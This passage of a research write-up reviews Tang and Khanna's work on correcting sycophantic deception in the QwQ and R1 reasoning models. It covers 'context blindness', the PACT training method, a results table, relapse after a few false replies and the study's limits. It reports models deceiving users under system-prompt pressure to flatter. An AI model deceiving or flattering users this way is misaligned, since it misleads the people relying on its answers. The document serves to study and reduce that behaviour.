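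Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. The model had written each target reply without seeing the system prompt, so training taught it to reason as if the system prompt weren't there. QwQ's reasoning under pressure mentioned the user 99.8% of the time before training and 34% afterwards. Scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, because those tests don't use a system prompt.

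Their revised training, PACT, starts the target reasoning with a short passage that mentions the pressure and states a decision to answer on the merits. It also alternates the corrections with ordinary system-prompt tasks, whose targets are the original model's replies. The table gives the results for QwQ.

| Training | Deception | Secrets kept, of 30 | Instructions followed | Reasoning mentions the user |
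|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 27 | 94.2% | 99.8% |
| Plain neutral targets | 0.7% | 2 | 74.8% | 34% |
| With the added passage only | 0.7% | 9 | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| With the ordinary tasks only | 0.0% | 26 | 94.4% | 40% |
| With both (PACT) | 1.0% | 28 | 93.6% | 99.4% |

R1 recovered similarly. It kept 25 secrets and followed 81.4% of instructions, and its deception rate was 2.5%. PACT did not make the correction more durable. Ten false replies to unseen questions raised the flag rate to 71.8% in QwQ and 77.7% in R1.

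The models also remained less willing to agree with users who were right. QwQ's acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 91.5% to 77.0% after PACT, and R1's fell from 88.9% to 52.8%. Most of this drop came on questions the models couldn't answer alone, where they couldn't tell a correct suggestion from a false one. Whether an assistant should defer to the user in that situation is a policy choice. Gupta and colleagues found the same loss in their models, where correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Using the known correct answers to choose the targets didn't solve the problem and mostly weakened the whole correction.

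### Limits and missing tests

Most of Tang and Khanna's results come from one training seed, although a second seed gave similar deception rates for the plain neutral targets (1.4% for QwQ and 5.8% for R1). Language models did all the judging. Two passes by Claude agreed on 42 of 47 flagged replies, but no human checked the verdicts. QwQ and R1 both have 32 billion parameters and come from the Qwen family. The transfer and probing tests used the plain targets, not PACT.

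The result may not hold for other models or for unprompted sycophancy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tested seven consistency methods on 108 models that researchers had trained to misbehave, and sycophancy generally increased. The results probably differ because Tang and Khanna's models usually answered truthfully without the pressure, so their neutral replies were good training targets.

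Tang and Khanna did not measure memorisation for individual examples. The average behaviour score must be small, because it equals the gap in deception between trained and unseen questions, and deception on unseen questions was only 0.7% and 2.5%. Individual scores could still identify a few questions that the model handles only because it trained on them. At the reported 1.5 seconds per step, training 20 adapters, each on half of the 500 examples, would take about two hours, and testing them would take perhaps 12 to 17 hours.

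They also didn't separate the shared and input-specific parts of the adapter. Gröger and colleagues ran a related test on six tasks. Their adapters kept 83% of the gain when switched on only while the model read the prompt, and 12% when switched on only while it wrote the answer. The same comparison could show whether the correction changes how QwQ reads the system prompt or how it reasons afterwards.

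The most important omission is a model that was never taught the behaviour, to be retrained alongside the corrected ones. It would have to ignore a system prompt that asks for flattery while still following other system prompts, and may be hard to find.
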